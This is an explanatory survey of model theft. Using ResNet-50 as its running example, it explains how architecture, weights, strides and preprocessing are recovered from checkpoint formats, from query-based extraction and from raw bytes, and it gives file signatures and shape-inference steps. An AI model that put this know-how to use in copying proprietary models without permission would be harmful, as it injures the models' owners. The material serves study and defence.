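# Model theft from stored files: recovering a neural network's architecture and weights, and the defences against it

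## What does someone who holds a model file still have to recover?

Model theft is the copying of a trained neural network without its owner's permission. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training gradually adjusts until the program performs its task well. Training takes data, computing time and expertise, none of which is needed to copy the finished weights. An owner who runs a network on a server keeps the weights there and sends out only answers. An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or camera, so the owner has to give the user a file that contains the weights.

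How much a model file reveals depends on its form and on what the copier wants from it. The running example is ResNet, a family of image classifiers that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. ResNet's general design is public, so the copier only has to recover the details of a particular trained version.

### How a ResNet turns an image into a label

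ResNet-50, a fifty-layer neural network, takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and returns 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Most of the computation in between is convolution. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. Each kernel produces one grid of numbers, called a channel. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 kernels, each covering 7 × 7 pixels in all three colours, which makes 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 weights. The kernels move two pixels at a time, so the output is 64 channels of 112 × 112.

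Batch normalisation follows each convolution. It rescales every channel by the formula

y = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is a value from the convolution, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance recorded during training, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned parameters. After training, μ, σ², ε, γ and β stay fixed, so the step multiplies each channel by one number and adds another. The next step is usually ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero.

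ResNet's distinguishing feature is the shortcut. Kaiming He and colleagues grouped the convolutions into blocks and had each block add its input to the output of its own layers, F, giving y = F(x) + x. Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of test images, more than the 27.94% for an 18-layer one. Adding shortcuts reduced the 34-layer error to 25.03%. The addition has no weights of its own, so someone copying ResNet-50 from a bare table of weights would find no trace of the shortcuts in twelve of its sixteen blocks. In the other four, the input and output differ in size, so the shortcut includes a small convolution with its own weights.

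At the end, the network averages each of its 2,048 channels to a single number. A fully connected layer, which has one weight for every pairing of an input with an output, turns those 2,048 numbers into the 1,000 scores. Adding up the layers in the published design gives 25,557,032 parameters, or about 102 megabytes at four bytes each.

### The parts a copier may want

| Part | In ResNet-50 | Where it usually sits |
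|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Sixteen blocks of three convolutions, their sizes, and the shortcuts around them | In the model file, or in separate program code |
| Attributes | Stride (how far a kernel moves at each step), padding (the border of zeros around the input) | With the architecture |
| Parameters | 25,557,032 learned numbers | In the model file |
| Input preparation | Crop to 224 × 224, subtract the average training image | In the code of the surrounding app |
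| Output meaning | The ordered list of 1,000 class names | In a label list, inside or beside the model file |

Attributes are part of the architecture, but they have their own row because the weights do not determine them. For example, a 3 × 3 convolution has the same array of weights whether it moves one pixel at a time or two.

Input preparation is easy to overlook. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone-based models and defences against them, places the resizing and normalising of images in a layer of app code that runs before the model. Without that code, someone who has every weight may still get poor predictions, with no error message to explain why. A missing label list is a smaller problem for anyone who can run the model, since they can feed it pictures of known objects and see which score is highest.

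### Readable, compiled and protected files

A model is easiest to copy from a readable file, one in a documented format that stores the parameters as ordinary arrays. The holder can move the file to their own computer, which they control completely, and run the model once they have the architecture, which only some formats include. Someone who has both the architecture and the weights has white-box access, rather than seeing only the model's outputs.

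Some developers first pass the model through a deep-learning compiler, such as TVM or Glow, which translates the network into machine code for a particular kind of processor. The resulting program, or model executable, contains instructions and blocks of numbers but need not contain a list of layers. Someone who holds the executable can run it on suitable hardware, which they normally control, so they can watch the computation as well as read the code. To retrain the model or reuse part of it in another network, they must first work out which instructions make up which operator.

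Without the key, the holder of an encrypted model file can neither read nor run it, so someone who took only the file from another person's server cannot recover the model. An on-device model, however, comes with an app that has to decrypt it in order to use it. The app's user can therefore run the model, and whether they can also recover the decrypted weights depends on how much of the machine they control. Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish a "model-level" attacker, who has the stored file, from an "execution-level" attacker, who can observe or interfere with the running process, including the memory where decrypted weights appear. A trusted execution environment, a processor area whose memory even the operating system cannot read, takes part of that control away from the device's owner.

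Obfuscation rewrites a model, without using a key, so that it still works but is hard to read or reuse. The holder can run an obfuscated model, usually on a machine they control, but still has to interpret it.

### Four grades of success

An *identical copy* has the same architecture and the same stored numbers as the original. Duplicating a readable file achieves this at once.

A *functionally equivalent copy* gives the same outputs as the original for every input, though its weights may differ. In the first block of ResNet-50, for instance, one convolution passes 64 channels to the next. Reordering those channels, together with their normalisation values and the matching weights in the following layer, leaves the block's output unchanged apart from rounding, and there are more than 10⁸⁹ such orderings. Doubling γ and β for one channel and halving the weights that the next convolution applies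 to it also preserves the output, because ReLU of a doubled value is double the ReLU. For most purposes the difference from an identical copy does not matter. Chen, Dong and colleagues point out in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that an attacker can use an equivalent model as a perfect substitute, for example to prepare inputs that will fool the original. Researchers who measure functional equivalence in practice allow outputs to differ by up to ε, and by more on a fraction δ of inputs.

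A *functionally similar copy* agrees with the original on most inputs of some kind. It can be scored by fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, mistakes included, or by task accuracy, which is how often it is right. Such a copy is usually made by training a new network on the original's answers, and there seems to be a limit to the fidelity this can reach. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which the copier had all the training data and training settings and used the original to label the data. The best fidelity was 93.4%. Random starting weights, the order of the training examples and small irregularities in graphics processors were enough to make the two networks differ. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that even very high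 agreement would not show that a copier had found the original weights.

A copier who has the *architecture only* avoids the design work but must still pay for the training. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their ResNets for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images each, or about 120 passes through 1.28 million photographs. The architecture of a standard ResNet is worth almost nothing to a copier because it is already published, but a company's unpublished design may be worth a good deal.

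### Copying a model through its answers

Someone without the file can still try to copy a model by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the standard threat to models that companies offer online. These attacks mostly produce copies that behave similarly to the original. A smaller line of research uses methods from code-breaking to seek functional equivalence, meaning that the copy gives the same output as the original for every input.

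An attacker can recover a ReLU network's weights from its outputs because the network is piecewise linear. Around almost any input, small changes to the input produce proportional changes in the output. The exceptions are critical points, where the value entering some neuron (one unit of a layer) crosses zero and ReLU switches the neuron on or off. For an input x and a small step d, the attacker computes f(x + d) + f(x − d) − 2f(x), where f is the network's output. The result is zero away from critical points. At a critical point of a first-layer neuron with weights w, it is a constant times |w·d|. By measuring this in enough different directions, the attacker recovers w up to a scale factor and a sign. The attacker determines the sign separately, then uses the recovered layer to work on the next. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov presented this attack in 2020.

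By 2024 Foerster and colleagues could extract a 16,721-parameter digit classifier in 98 minutes. That year Chen, Dong and colleagues recovered networks of up to about 100,000 parameters from the predicted label alone, in several hours on a single processor core. However, their method works only on networks with a single output, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

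Depth has been a greater obstacle to extraction than parameter count. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) extracted a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, about 25,000 parameters, in roughly 19 hours. They recovered 99.90% of the weights that can affect the output, but only 73% of possible inputs were unaffected by the missing weights. On another network, with layers of sixteen neurons, the attack stalled at the seventh layer. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only the output labels to copy trained networks sixteen neurons wide and up to six hidden layers deep, with over 98% agreement on random inputs.

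Researchers have only recently begun to recover the weights of convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, and only for small networks. In *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked a modern form of LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network from 1998 with about 62,000 parameters. They recovered both convolutional layers and 93.33% of the weights in the next layer. The same researchers then recovered the convolutional layers using only the network's predicted labels (*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, 2026). These layers have 2,572 parameters in total, and recovering them took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries.

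All of these attackers knew the architecture in advance. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption for small convolutional networks. A weight vector recovered at a critical point is zero everywhere except on the patch of input that the kernel covers. The patch's width gives the kernel size, the smallest distance between patches gives the stride, and patches cut off at the image edge reveal the padding. The method correctly identified the architecture of every network tested.

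ResNet-50 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the network that was recovered in 98 minutes, and about 250 times as many as the 100,000-parameter ones. The attacks also assume a plain chain of layers, without shortcuts, and they generally require the freedom to submit arbitrary inputs and a target that computes with 64-bit precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules them out for its own targets, which are larger convolutional networks that compute in 16 bits, and on-device models often store their weights at lower precision still. Side channels such as a chip's power use, its electromagnetic emissions or the timing of its cache memory can also reveal parts of a model without access to the file. Someone with a readable file needs none of these methods, because the file contains all 25.6 million parameters at the precision the model uses, and copying them takes only as long as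 copying 102 megabytes.

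## What does a ResNet checkpoint reveal when it is opened?

Some model files, such as PyTorch state dicts and safetensors files, hold only named arrays of numbers. Other formats, including ONNX, TorchScript, LiteRT (formerly TensorFlow Lite), Core ML and ExecuTorch, also hold the computation graph, which records how the operators connect. Someone who opens a file of named arrays gets every weight of a ResNet but has to supply the program that uses them. A graph file also contains most of that program.

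Researchers who exchange checkpoints usually have the model's code already, so they need only the arrays. A phone app contains an inference engine, a general library that implements a fixed set of operators and applies them as the model file specifies. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) points out that developers rely on a few of these engines, most of them open-source. An analyst can therefore usually recognise a model file by a few characteristic bytes or names.

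| Format | Contents | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch state dict | Arrays | ZIP archive with an entry `data.pkl` and a folder `data`, but no folder `code` |
| safetensors | Arrays | The ninth byte is "{", the start of a readable header |
| TorchScript | Arrays and graph | ZIP archive that also has a folder `code` and an entry `constants.pkl` |
| ONNX | Arrays and graph | No fixed mark, but operator names such as "Conv" appear as plain text |
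| LiteRT | Arrays and graph | "TFL3" in bytes 5 to 8 |
| ExecuTorch | Arrays and graph | "ET" and two digits in bytes 5 to 8 |
| Core ML | Arrays and graph | No fixed mark; usually the file name ending `.mlmodel`, or a folder of compiled parts |

### How the arrays lie in the file

PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, saves a checkpoint as an uncompressed ZIP archive. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the entry `data.pkl` lists the arrays with their names, number types and shapes, using pickle, Python's format for storing objects. The `data` folder holds the arrays' numbers, with one file for each block of storage, and two small entries record the byte order and the format version. PyTorch can list every array's name, shape and position in the archive without loading any weights.

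A checkpoint sometimes contains more data than its named arrays. Several arrays can share one block of storage, and saving any of them writes the whole block to the file. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, saving the first five values of a 999-value array stores all 999. Opening a pickle file can also be risky, because the file can contain instructions that run code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default accepted only the types of object that a state dict needs, plus a few other simple types.

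PyTorch's developers recommend saving the state dict rather than the whole model object. Saving the whole object also stores settings such as stride and the names of the Python classes involved, but not the code of those classes.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes models, designed the safetensors format to avoid pickle. Its *Crate safetensors* describes the layout. The first eight bytes give the length of a plain-text header, which follows them and lists each array's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. The rest of the file is raw values, with no gaps. For the first convolution of ResNet-50, the header would list a name, the type "F32" (four-byte numbers), the shape 64 × 3 × 7 × 7, and start and end positions 37,632 bytes apart, which allows four bytes for each of the 9,408 weights. The header may also include free-text notes, but the format has no place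 for code.

### Reading ResNet-50 from its array names

PyTorch's library of image models, torchvision, includes a ResNet-50 whose state dict has 320 arrays. One of them is `layer3.5.conv2.weight`. The name shows that it belongs to the middle convolution of block 5 in the third stage (a run of blocks that share the same width). Blocks are numbered from zero, so block 5 is the sixth. The highest block numbers in the four stages are 2, 3, 5 and 2, so the stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks.

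The array's shape is 256 × 256 × 3 × 3. The first number is the count of kernels, and therefore of output channels; then come the input channels and the kernel's height and width. The convolution before it has shape 256 × 1024 × 1 × 1, and the one after it 1024 × 256 × 1 × 1. So the block squeezes 1,024 channels into 256, applies a 3 × 3 kernel to those, and expands the result to 1,024 again. He and colleagues called this design a bottleneck. Every block of ResNet-50 follows the same pattern at a different width:

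| Array names begin with | Blocks | Channels in a typical block | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| `conv1`, `bn1` | none | 3 → 64 | 9,536 |
| `layer1` | 3 | 256 → 64 → 256 | 215,808 |
| `layer2` | 4 | 512 → 128 → 512 | 1,219,584 |
| `layer3` | 6 | 1,024 → 256 → 1,024 | 7,098,368 |
| `layer4` | 3 | 2,048 → 512 → 2,048 | 14,964,736 |
| `fc` | none | 2,048 → 1,000 | 2,049,000 |

The parameters add up to 25,557,032, the figure PyTorch lists for this model. Almost 60% of them are in the three blocks of the last stage, because the number of weights in a convolution grows with the square of the width.

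ResNet-50 has 53 convolutions. Sixteen blocks contain three each, one more comes at the start, and four of the shortcuts have one of their own. Each convolution is followed by a batch-normalisation layer, and the network ends with a single fully connected layer. The "50" in the name counts only the 49 convolutions on the main path and the fully connected layer.

The number of arrays follows from the same count. In AImageLab's *Source code for backbone.ResNetBottleneck*, a public copy of torchvision's code, the 53 convolutions have no added constant, so each stores one array. Each convolution's batch normalisation stores five: γ, β, μ, σ² and a counter of the training batches the layer has processed. The final layer stores two, a 1000 × 2048 array of weights and an array of 1,000 constants. The total is 53 + 265 + 2 = 320 arrays. The counters can also show roughly how long the owner trained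 the network.

The parameters take up 102,228,128 bytes at four bytes each, and the recorded means, variances and counters add 212,904. PyTorch lists the file at 97.8 MB, or about 102.5 million bytes if a megabyte is 1,048,576 bytes. Names, shapes and padding therefore account for only about a tenth of a megabyte.

Shapes also reveal some of the order of steps. In most blocks of the first stage, the block's input has 256 channels, but the first normalisation layer has only 64 values of each kind. The normalisation must therefore come after the convolution that reduces 256 channels to 64. The final layer's 2,048 inputs show that the network reduces each channel to one number before classifying. If it passed on the whole 7 × 7 grid for each channel, the layer would need 2,048 × 49 = 100,352 inputs.

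### What the names and shapes leave open

A state dict has no entry for an operator that stores no numbers. PyTorch's documentation includes a toy network with a ReLU between two fully connected layers. Its state dict has four arrays, two for each fully connected layer, and none for the ReLU. ResNet-50's state dict likewise omits every ReLU, every addition that joins a shortcut to its block, the averaging before the final layer, and a pooling step near the start that keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 patch. PyTorch's Python code for the bottleneck block specifies the block's ReLUs and additions, but the checkpoint does not include that code.

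The arrays still narrow down the activation function. Some activation functions have learned parameters, such as PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned slope. The checkpoint contains no such parameters, which rules out these functions but not ReLU, tanh or a ReLU variant with a fixed slope for negative values.

Like stride and padding, dilation (the spacing between the pixels under a kernel) does not affect an array's shape. Someone who knows where the shortcuts run can still work out many of these settings. In the twelve blocks whose shortcuts have no weights, the input and output must have the same height and width, so every convolution there has a stride of one. Without padding, a 3 × 3 kernel would shrink a 56 × 56 grid to 54 × 54 and the addition would fail, so these kernels need one pixel of padding on each side.

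The arrays do not fix the stride in the first block of each stage, because the shortcut there has its own convolution and can shrink the grid too. If each of these four blocks either keeps the grid's size or halves it in one of its three convolutions, there are 4⁴ = 256 combinations. The network's first convolution has no shortcut around it, so the arrays do not fix its stride of two or its padding of three either. The size of the final layer does not help, because the network averages each channel down to one number and so accepts grids of any size. A copy with every stride set to one would run without an error.

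The checkpoint stores five arrays for each batch normalisation layer, but not the layer's constant ε. PyTorch's default is 0.00001, and some other frameworks use 0.001. Replacing 0.00001 with 0.001 shrinks the output scale by about 0.05% for a channel with a variance of 1, and by 29% for a channel with a variance of 0.001. A wrong ε therefore mainly affects channels that varied little in training, and a copy can look almost right while giving different scores.

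The checkpoint does not record how to prepare input images. For torchvision's ResNet-50, the app must rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, subtract 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue channels, and divide by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A red value of 128 becomes about 0.07. The stored statistics can help to check the scaling, because σ² in the first normalisation layer records the variance of the first convolution's outputs during training. Raw pixel values from 0 to 255 would make that variance more than 3,000 times as large, so running ordinary photographs through the convolution and comparing the variance of its outputs with σ² would show that the pixels had not been scaled.

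Finer differences are harder to see. PyTorch offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights with the same parameter count. For the older set, the app resizes the image to 256 pixels before cropping it to 224. For the newer set, it resizes to 232, as PyTorch specifies. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes another ResNet-50, trained on 224-pixel images and tested on 288-pixel ones.

Finally, the checkpoint stores the last layer's 1,000 rows in order but without their class names. PyTorch publishes the class list for its own weights, beginning with tench, goldfish and great white shark, but a private classifier's list may exist only in the app that uses it.

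### Two networks with the same arrays

ResNet-50 halves the height and width of its grid at the start of the second, third and fourth stages. In the original design (v1), the first 1 × 1 convolution in each of these stages does this by moving two pixels at a time, a stride of two. Torchvision's version (v1.5) gives that convolution a stride of one and the 3 × 3 convolution after it a stride of two. Both versions have the same number of arrays, with the same names and shapes.

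The two versions compute different things, even though their output grids are the same size. For example, the first block of the second stage reduces a 56 × 56 grid to 28 × 28 in both. In v1, the block's 1 × 1 convolution has a stride of two, so it reads every other pixel in each direction, which is a quarter of the positions. The shortcut's convolution reads the same quarter, so the other three quarters contribute nothing to the block's output. In v1.5, the 1 × 1 convolution processes all 3,136 positions, and the 3 × 3 convolution has the stride of two. Its patches overlap, so every position contributes to the output.

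Because of the extra positions, v1.5 performs about 231 million more multiplications per image than v1, an increase of roughly 6%. PyTorch's documentation page for these models, *ResNet*, states that the change improves accuracy but gives no figure. A plausible reason is that v1.5 preserves information that v1 discards. PyTorch reports a much larger gap between its own two sets of weights, V1 and V2, which reach 76.130% and 80.858% accuracy on ImageNet. Both sets use the v1.5 architecture, and the gap comes from the different training recipes that their labels refer to.

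For someone copying the model, the difference in accuracy between v1 and v1.5 matters less than the effect of mixing one version's weights with the other's code. If they load v1.5 weights into v1 code, the 1 × 1 convolution drops three quarters of the positions, and the 3 × 3 kernel combines values twice as far apart in the image as in training. The output still has the expected size, so the program runs normally but predicts less accurately. The drop in accuracy depends on the weights, and the only way to measure it is to run both versions.

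### Filling the gaps with public code and test images

The array names usually identify the code that produced them. A copier who recognises torchvision's names can build an empty ResNet-50 from torchvision's public code and load the arrays into it. PyTorch checks that every name and shape matches, and a match across all 320 arrays is strong evidence that the general design is right. The code supplies the ReLUs, the additions, the padding, ε and a set of strides. PyTorch's check does not cover these settings, so the owner's may have been different.

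The copier can narrow down the strides by checking which variants public software supports. MMAction, a library for recognising actions in video, has a setting that can be "pytorch", which puts a stride of two in the 3 × 3 convolution, or "caffe", which selects the other arrangement. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmcv.cnn.resnet* has the same setting. This leaves two of the 256 combinations, and the copier can test both on photographs of known objects and keep the more accurate one.

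The number of photographs needed to detect a mistake depends on how much it lowers accuracy. On a random sample of 100, the measured accuracy of a 76% model typically varies by about four percentage points. A sample of that size is enough to detect an error that lowers accuracy by twenty points, as a badly wrong input scale might, but not one that lowers it by half a point. A quick test can miss small errors, perhaps including a resize to 256 pixels instead of 232, but these also reduce the copy's value only slightly.

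The copier can also work out what the outputs mean by running sample images through the model, as Guyomard and colleagues did with the model from SafetyCore, an Android service that detects sensitive images. If the classes are private, though, the copier has to guess which images to try and may not identify a rare class.

All of this works because ResNet's code is public. If a company changed the activation function or added steps that have no weights, the checkpoint would still load into the public code, but the resulting network would predict badly. The copier would then have to search for the difference, and the checkpoint alone might not contain enough information to find it.

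### What a computation graph adds

A graph file removes most of the guesswork because it lists the operators and their settings. The clearest example is ONNX, an open format for moving models between frameworks. In its specification, a graph contains a list of nodes, each representing one use of an operator. A node lists its operator, inputs, outputs and attributes. Two nodes are connected when one's output name appears among the other's inputs. The graph also holds the weights in a list of named arrays.

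In a ResNet stored this way, a shortcut appears as an addition whose inputs are the output of the block's own layers and a value with the same name as the block's input. Guyomard and colleagues show a small ONNX network whose convolution lists its kernel shape, padding, stride and dilation. Anyone could therefore tell a ResNet v1 file from a v1.5 file, because the two would differ in the strides of three pairs of convolutions.

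An ONNX file is encoded with Protocol Buffers, a general-purpose format that numbers every field and puts no fixed signature in the file. Every ONNX model must state its format version in field 1, so the file usually begins with the byte 08 followed by the version. Guyomard and colleagues look for text that starts with "onnx::", though the specification does not require this prefix.

LiteRT, Google's engine for running models on phones and small devices, stores them in FlatBuffers, an encoding that lets a program read any field directly. The file starts with a four-byte pointer, followed by "TFL3". It lists the model's operators in the order they run, according to the format's published schema (TensorFlow, 2017). Each convolution has fields for padding, horizontal and vertical stride, dilation and a "fused" activation, which is a ReLU or similar function that the engine applies as part of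 the convolution. The operators refer to their weights by position in a separate list of buffers, so even a file without array names shows which weights belong to which layer.

Storing the architecture takes very little space. In a small example broken down by TensorFlow's model analysis tool, all but 1,476 of the file's 16,789,040 bytes are buffers, which mostly hold weights.

TorchScript, a format for running PyTorch models outside Python, stores the graph as valid Python source code in the archive's `code` folder. According to PyTorch's *TorchScript serialization*, its designers tried to keep the code readable and preserve the developer's variable names. Most constants appear in the code as ordinary numbers. To help with debugging, the archive also maps each piece of code to its place in the developer's original files. Someone who copies the archive therefore gets something close to the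 model's program, which a state dict does not contain.

Core ML, Apple's engine, can include more of the input preparation than the others. In Apple's *NeuralNetwork*, a model is a list of layers with named inputs and outputs, and it can begin with an image scaler that multiplies all pixel values by one number and adds a separate constant to each colour. Torchvision's preparation divides the three colours by slightly different numbers, so a developer who converts that ResNet must either approximate them with a single value or add the division to the network as a layer. Apple's *MLModelDescription* shows that classifier models can also include their labels, which would give the copier all 1,000 class names. LiteRT developers can record similar information in an optional metadata schema.

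Apple's build tools compile a Core ML model before it goes into an app. In the older layout that Fritz AI's *Reverse Engineering Core ML* examined, the compiled model was a folder of data files, not machine code. One file described the layers, another held the weights in numbered sections, and others held shapes and labels. The layer file referred to the weights by section number, which was enough to rebuild a convolution layer. According to Apple's *Model APIs*, the newer type of Core ML model, the ML program, also stores its weights apart from the graph. Someone who copies only one part gets the architecture or the weights, but not both.

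ExecuTorch, PyTorch's newer engine for phones, uses the same FlatBuffers structure as LiteRT. PyTorch's *pte file format* puts "ET" and two digits after the opening pointer, sometimes followed by an extra header that starts with "eh" and gives the position of the data after the program. Developers can also put named data in a separate file, described in PyTorch's *ptd file format*. That data may be ordinary arrays or blocks for a backend, the software that runs a model on particular hardware. Backend makers do not publish the layout of these blocks.

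Custom operators, like these private blocks, are an exception to the rule that graph files are readable. ONNX, LiteRT and Core ML all let developers add custom operators, and the file then gives each operator's name and settings but need not include the code that runs it. In LiteRT, even the settings are stored as bytes in a format that only the developer's code needs to be able to read. A standard ResNet needs no custom operators, so its graph file normally leaves only the input preparation and the class names unspecified, and a Core ML file may include those too.

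## What can be learned when names and shapes are missing?

The private blocks inside an ExecuTorch file, a file in a company's own format, and a copy of part of a phone's memory can all look like nothing more than a long run of bytes. An analyst with only these bytes can usually recognise trained weights and often work out the shapes of the arrays, but finding out what task the network performs is much harder. In 2026 several groups tried to do this by giving the raw numbers to large language models.

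### How weights look among other bytes

A ResNet checkpoint usually holds 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The exponent sets a power of two and the fraction gives the position between that power and the next, so 0.02 is written as 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. Most weights in a trained network are small and of similar size, so their exponents take only a few values. Their signs and fractions look almost random.

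In the usual byte order, 0.02 is stored as the four bytes 0A D7 A3 3C. The last byte holds the sign and seven of the eight exponent bits. It is 3C for every weight from about 0.008 to 0.031, and BC for the corresponding negative weights. Every fourth byte of a weight file is therefore one of a few values, while the three bytes in between vary almost freely.

Entropy measures this unevenness. It is the average number of bits per value that an ideal code would need, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the frequency of each possible value. The entropy of a byte ranges from zero, if it never changes, to 8 bits, if it takes all 256 values equally often.

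The best measurements come from work on lossless compression, which shrinks model files without changing any weight. Much of it concerns BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.69 to 3.35 bits of entropy in the exponent, against 6.97 out of 7 in the fraction. In the language models that *ZipServ* (2026) examined, the seven most common exponents covered more than 95% of the weights. In a ResNet that *ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) studied, about 50 of the 256 possible exponents appeared, and 17 of them accounted for almost 99.9% of the parameters.

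Encrypted data has no such pattern, because good encryption makes every byte value equally likely at every position. Plain English text differs from weights because it leaves the top bit of each byte at zero, which limits its entropy to 7 bits per byte, and because its words recur. Machine code also repeats, since compilers often produce the same short instruction sequences. Weights hardly repeat. Hershcovitch and colleagues found that compressors that look only for repeated sequences saved nothing on ordinary models. When they shuffled a model's parameters at random, its exponents compressed almost exactly as well as before, which would not happen with text.

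An analyst can look for this signature in a small sample. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a study of models on Apple devices, describes a scanner that needs only 64 KiB of data, enough for 16,384 weights at four bytes each.

A simpler test uses the entropy of the whole file. If the weights follow a bell curve, a 32-bit file has roughly 7.4 bits of entropy per byte and a BF16 file about 6.2. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of models in phone apps, therefore treated files above 7.99 as encrypted. *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022) checked this threshold on 50 randomly chosen flagged files, and a standard model viewer could open none of them. However, compressed files also have high entropy, and the check did not measure how many encrypted files the threshold misses. It would miss small ones, because a random file of 8 KB, the smallest size that *Mind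 Your Weight(s)* considered, is too short to contain all 256 byte values equally often and averages only about 7.98.

Clustered exponents show that a block contains numbers of similar size, but not that they are trained weights. *LCT* (2026) calculated that random numbers from a bell curve, rounded to BF16, have an exponent entropy of 2.545 bits, almost the same as trained weights. Sound recordings stored as floating-point numbers and newly initialised networks could also pass the test. An untrained ResNet can be told apart from a trained one because Torchvision's code starts every γ at one and every β at zero, producing long runs of identical values that training breaks up.

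Quantised models, which store weights as small integers, are harder to recognise because they have no exponents. The integers still tend to cluster around zero, and *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) reports large redundancy even in four-bit formats. When Hershcovitch and colleagues compressed finished files, some quantised models shrank to between 85% and 91% of their original size, but others, in a format called GGUF, did not shrink at all. These GGUF files could be mistaken for encrypted ones if judged by entropy alone.

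### From lengths to shapes

After finding the weights, the analyst has to divide them into arrays. Many formats keep each array in its own buffer, which gives the lengths directly. If the weights come from a ResNet state dict as one unbroken run, the batch-normalisation values can serve as markers. The recorded variances, σ², are never negative, whereas roughly half of a convolution's weights are. A stretch of 64 positive numbers would occur by chance about once in 2⁶⁴ tries, so the variance arrays are easy to spot. The length of each variance array also equals the number of output channels of the convolution before it.

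Developers often merge batch normalisation into the convolutions before they ship a model, which removes these markers. The analyst then has to look for changes in the typical size of the weights, but these are not always visible. Bravo and colleagues compared the exponents of 48 chunks from each of six models and found that 14.3% to 49.5% of the pairs, depending on the model, were close enough to count as similar.

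The length of a weight array narrows down its possible shapes, because the dimensions must multiply to that length. The first convolution of a ResNet, for example, has 9,408 weights. If the input is a colour image, each kernel covers three channels, so the number of kernels times the pixels in each is 9,408 / 3 = 3,136. If the kernels are also square with an odd width, as is usual, there are either 64 kernels of 7 × 7 pixels or 3,136 kernels of a single pixel. The first is much more likely, because the second would be a bizarre design.

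Later layers are more ambiguous because the number of input channels is no longer known. An array of 36,864 weights could be 64 × 64 × 3 × 3, as in ResNet, 128 × 32 × 3 × 3, or a 1 × 1 convolution from 192 channels to 192. Even if every kernel is 1 × 1 or 3 × 3, 52 combinations of input and output channels fit. The neighbouring arrays usually narrow this to one. If the variance array that follows has 64 values and the previous layer also produced 64 channels, each kernel has 36,864 ÷ (64 × 64) = 9 weights, so it is 3 × 3. This reasoning also works for unpublished designs, as long as the analyst can tell which layer feeds which.

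For a known family, the order of the lengths is enough. These are the first six convolution arrays in three ResNets, in the order torchvision stores them:

| Position | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,408 | 9,408 | 9,408 |
| 2 | 36,864 | 36,864 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 36,864 | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| 4 | 36,864 | 36,864 | 16,384 |
| 5 | 36,864 | 36,864 | 16,384 |
| 6 | 73,728 | 36,864 | 16,384 |

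The second array separates ResNet-50 from the two smaller networks, and the sixth separates those two from each other. ResNet-101 differs from ResNet-50 only in having more blocks in its third stage, so the analyst has to read further or count the whole file to tell them apart.

The total number of values in a file may not match the model's published parameter count, because the file can also store values that are not trained. ResNet-18 has 11,689,512 trained parameters, but its state dict also holds the running means and variances of 4,800 channels, which add 9,600 numbers and bring the total to 11,699,112. It also holds twenty batch counters. These are eight-byte integers, so a program that reads the raw data as four-byte numbers will count another 40.

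The total also depends on the number of classes. Each class adds 513 parameters to ResNet-18 (512 weights and one constant), and the rest of the network has 11,176,512. A total of 11,181,642 therefore means ten classes. If the count includes the running statistics, the same calculation gives about 28.7 classes, and the analyst might wrongly rule out ResNet-18. A whole number is only modest evidence for ResNet-18, because about one total in 513 would give one by chance. A match across the full sequence of lengths is much stronger evidence.

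### Do the numbers show what a network was trained for?

Knowing how many classes a network has reveals little about what they are. The first and last layers are the natural places to look for more, because the first layer's weights apply directly to the input and the last layer's weights lead directly to the classes. In the layers between them, the meaning of a weight depends on all the layers before it.

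Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2 November 2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a network was trained to do from its raw weights. They had trained four small networks to play grid versions of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Astra received the 17,253 weights of one network as text, with no calculator or way to run code, and had to name the game. It was right all four times, and 99% confident about Breakout. It also named the shapes that three small image-generating networks drew.

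*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) goes through the experiments in that post one by one. In three of them, Astra worked from raw numbers alone, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, including an edit that stopped one from getting stuck in loops, Astra used Python, and in some it could also run the model.

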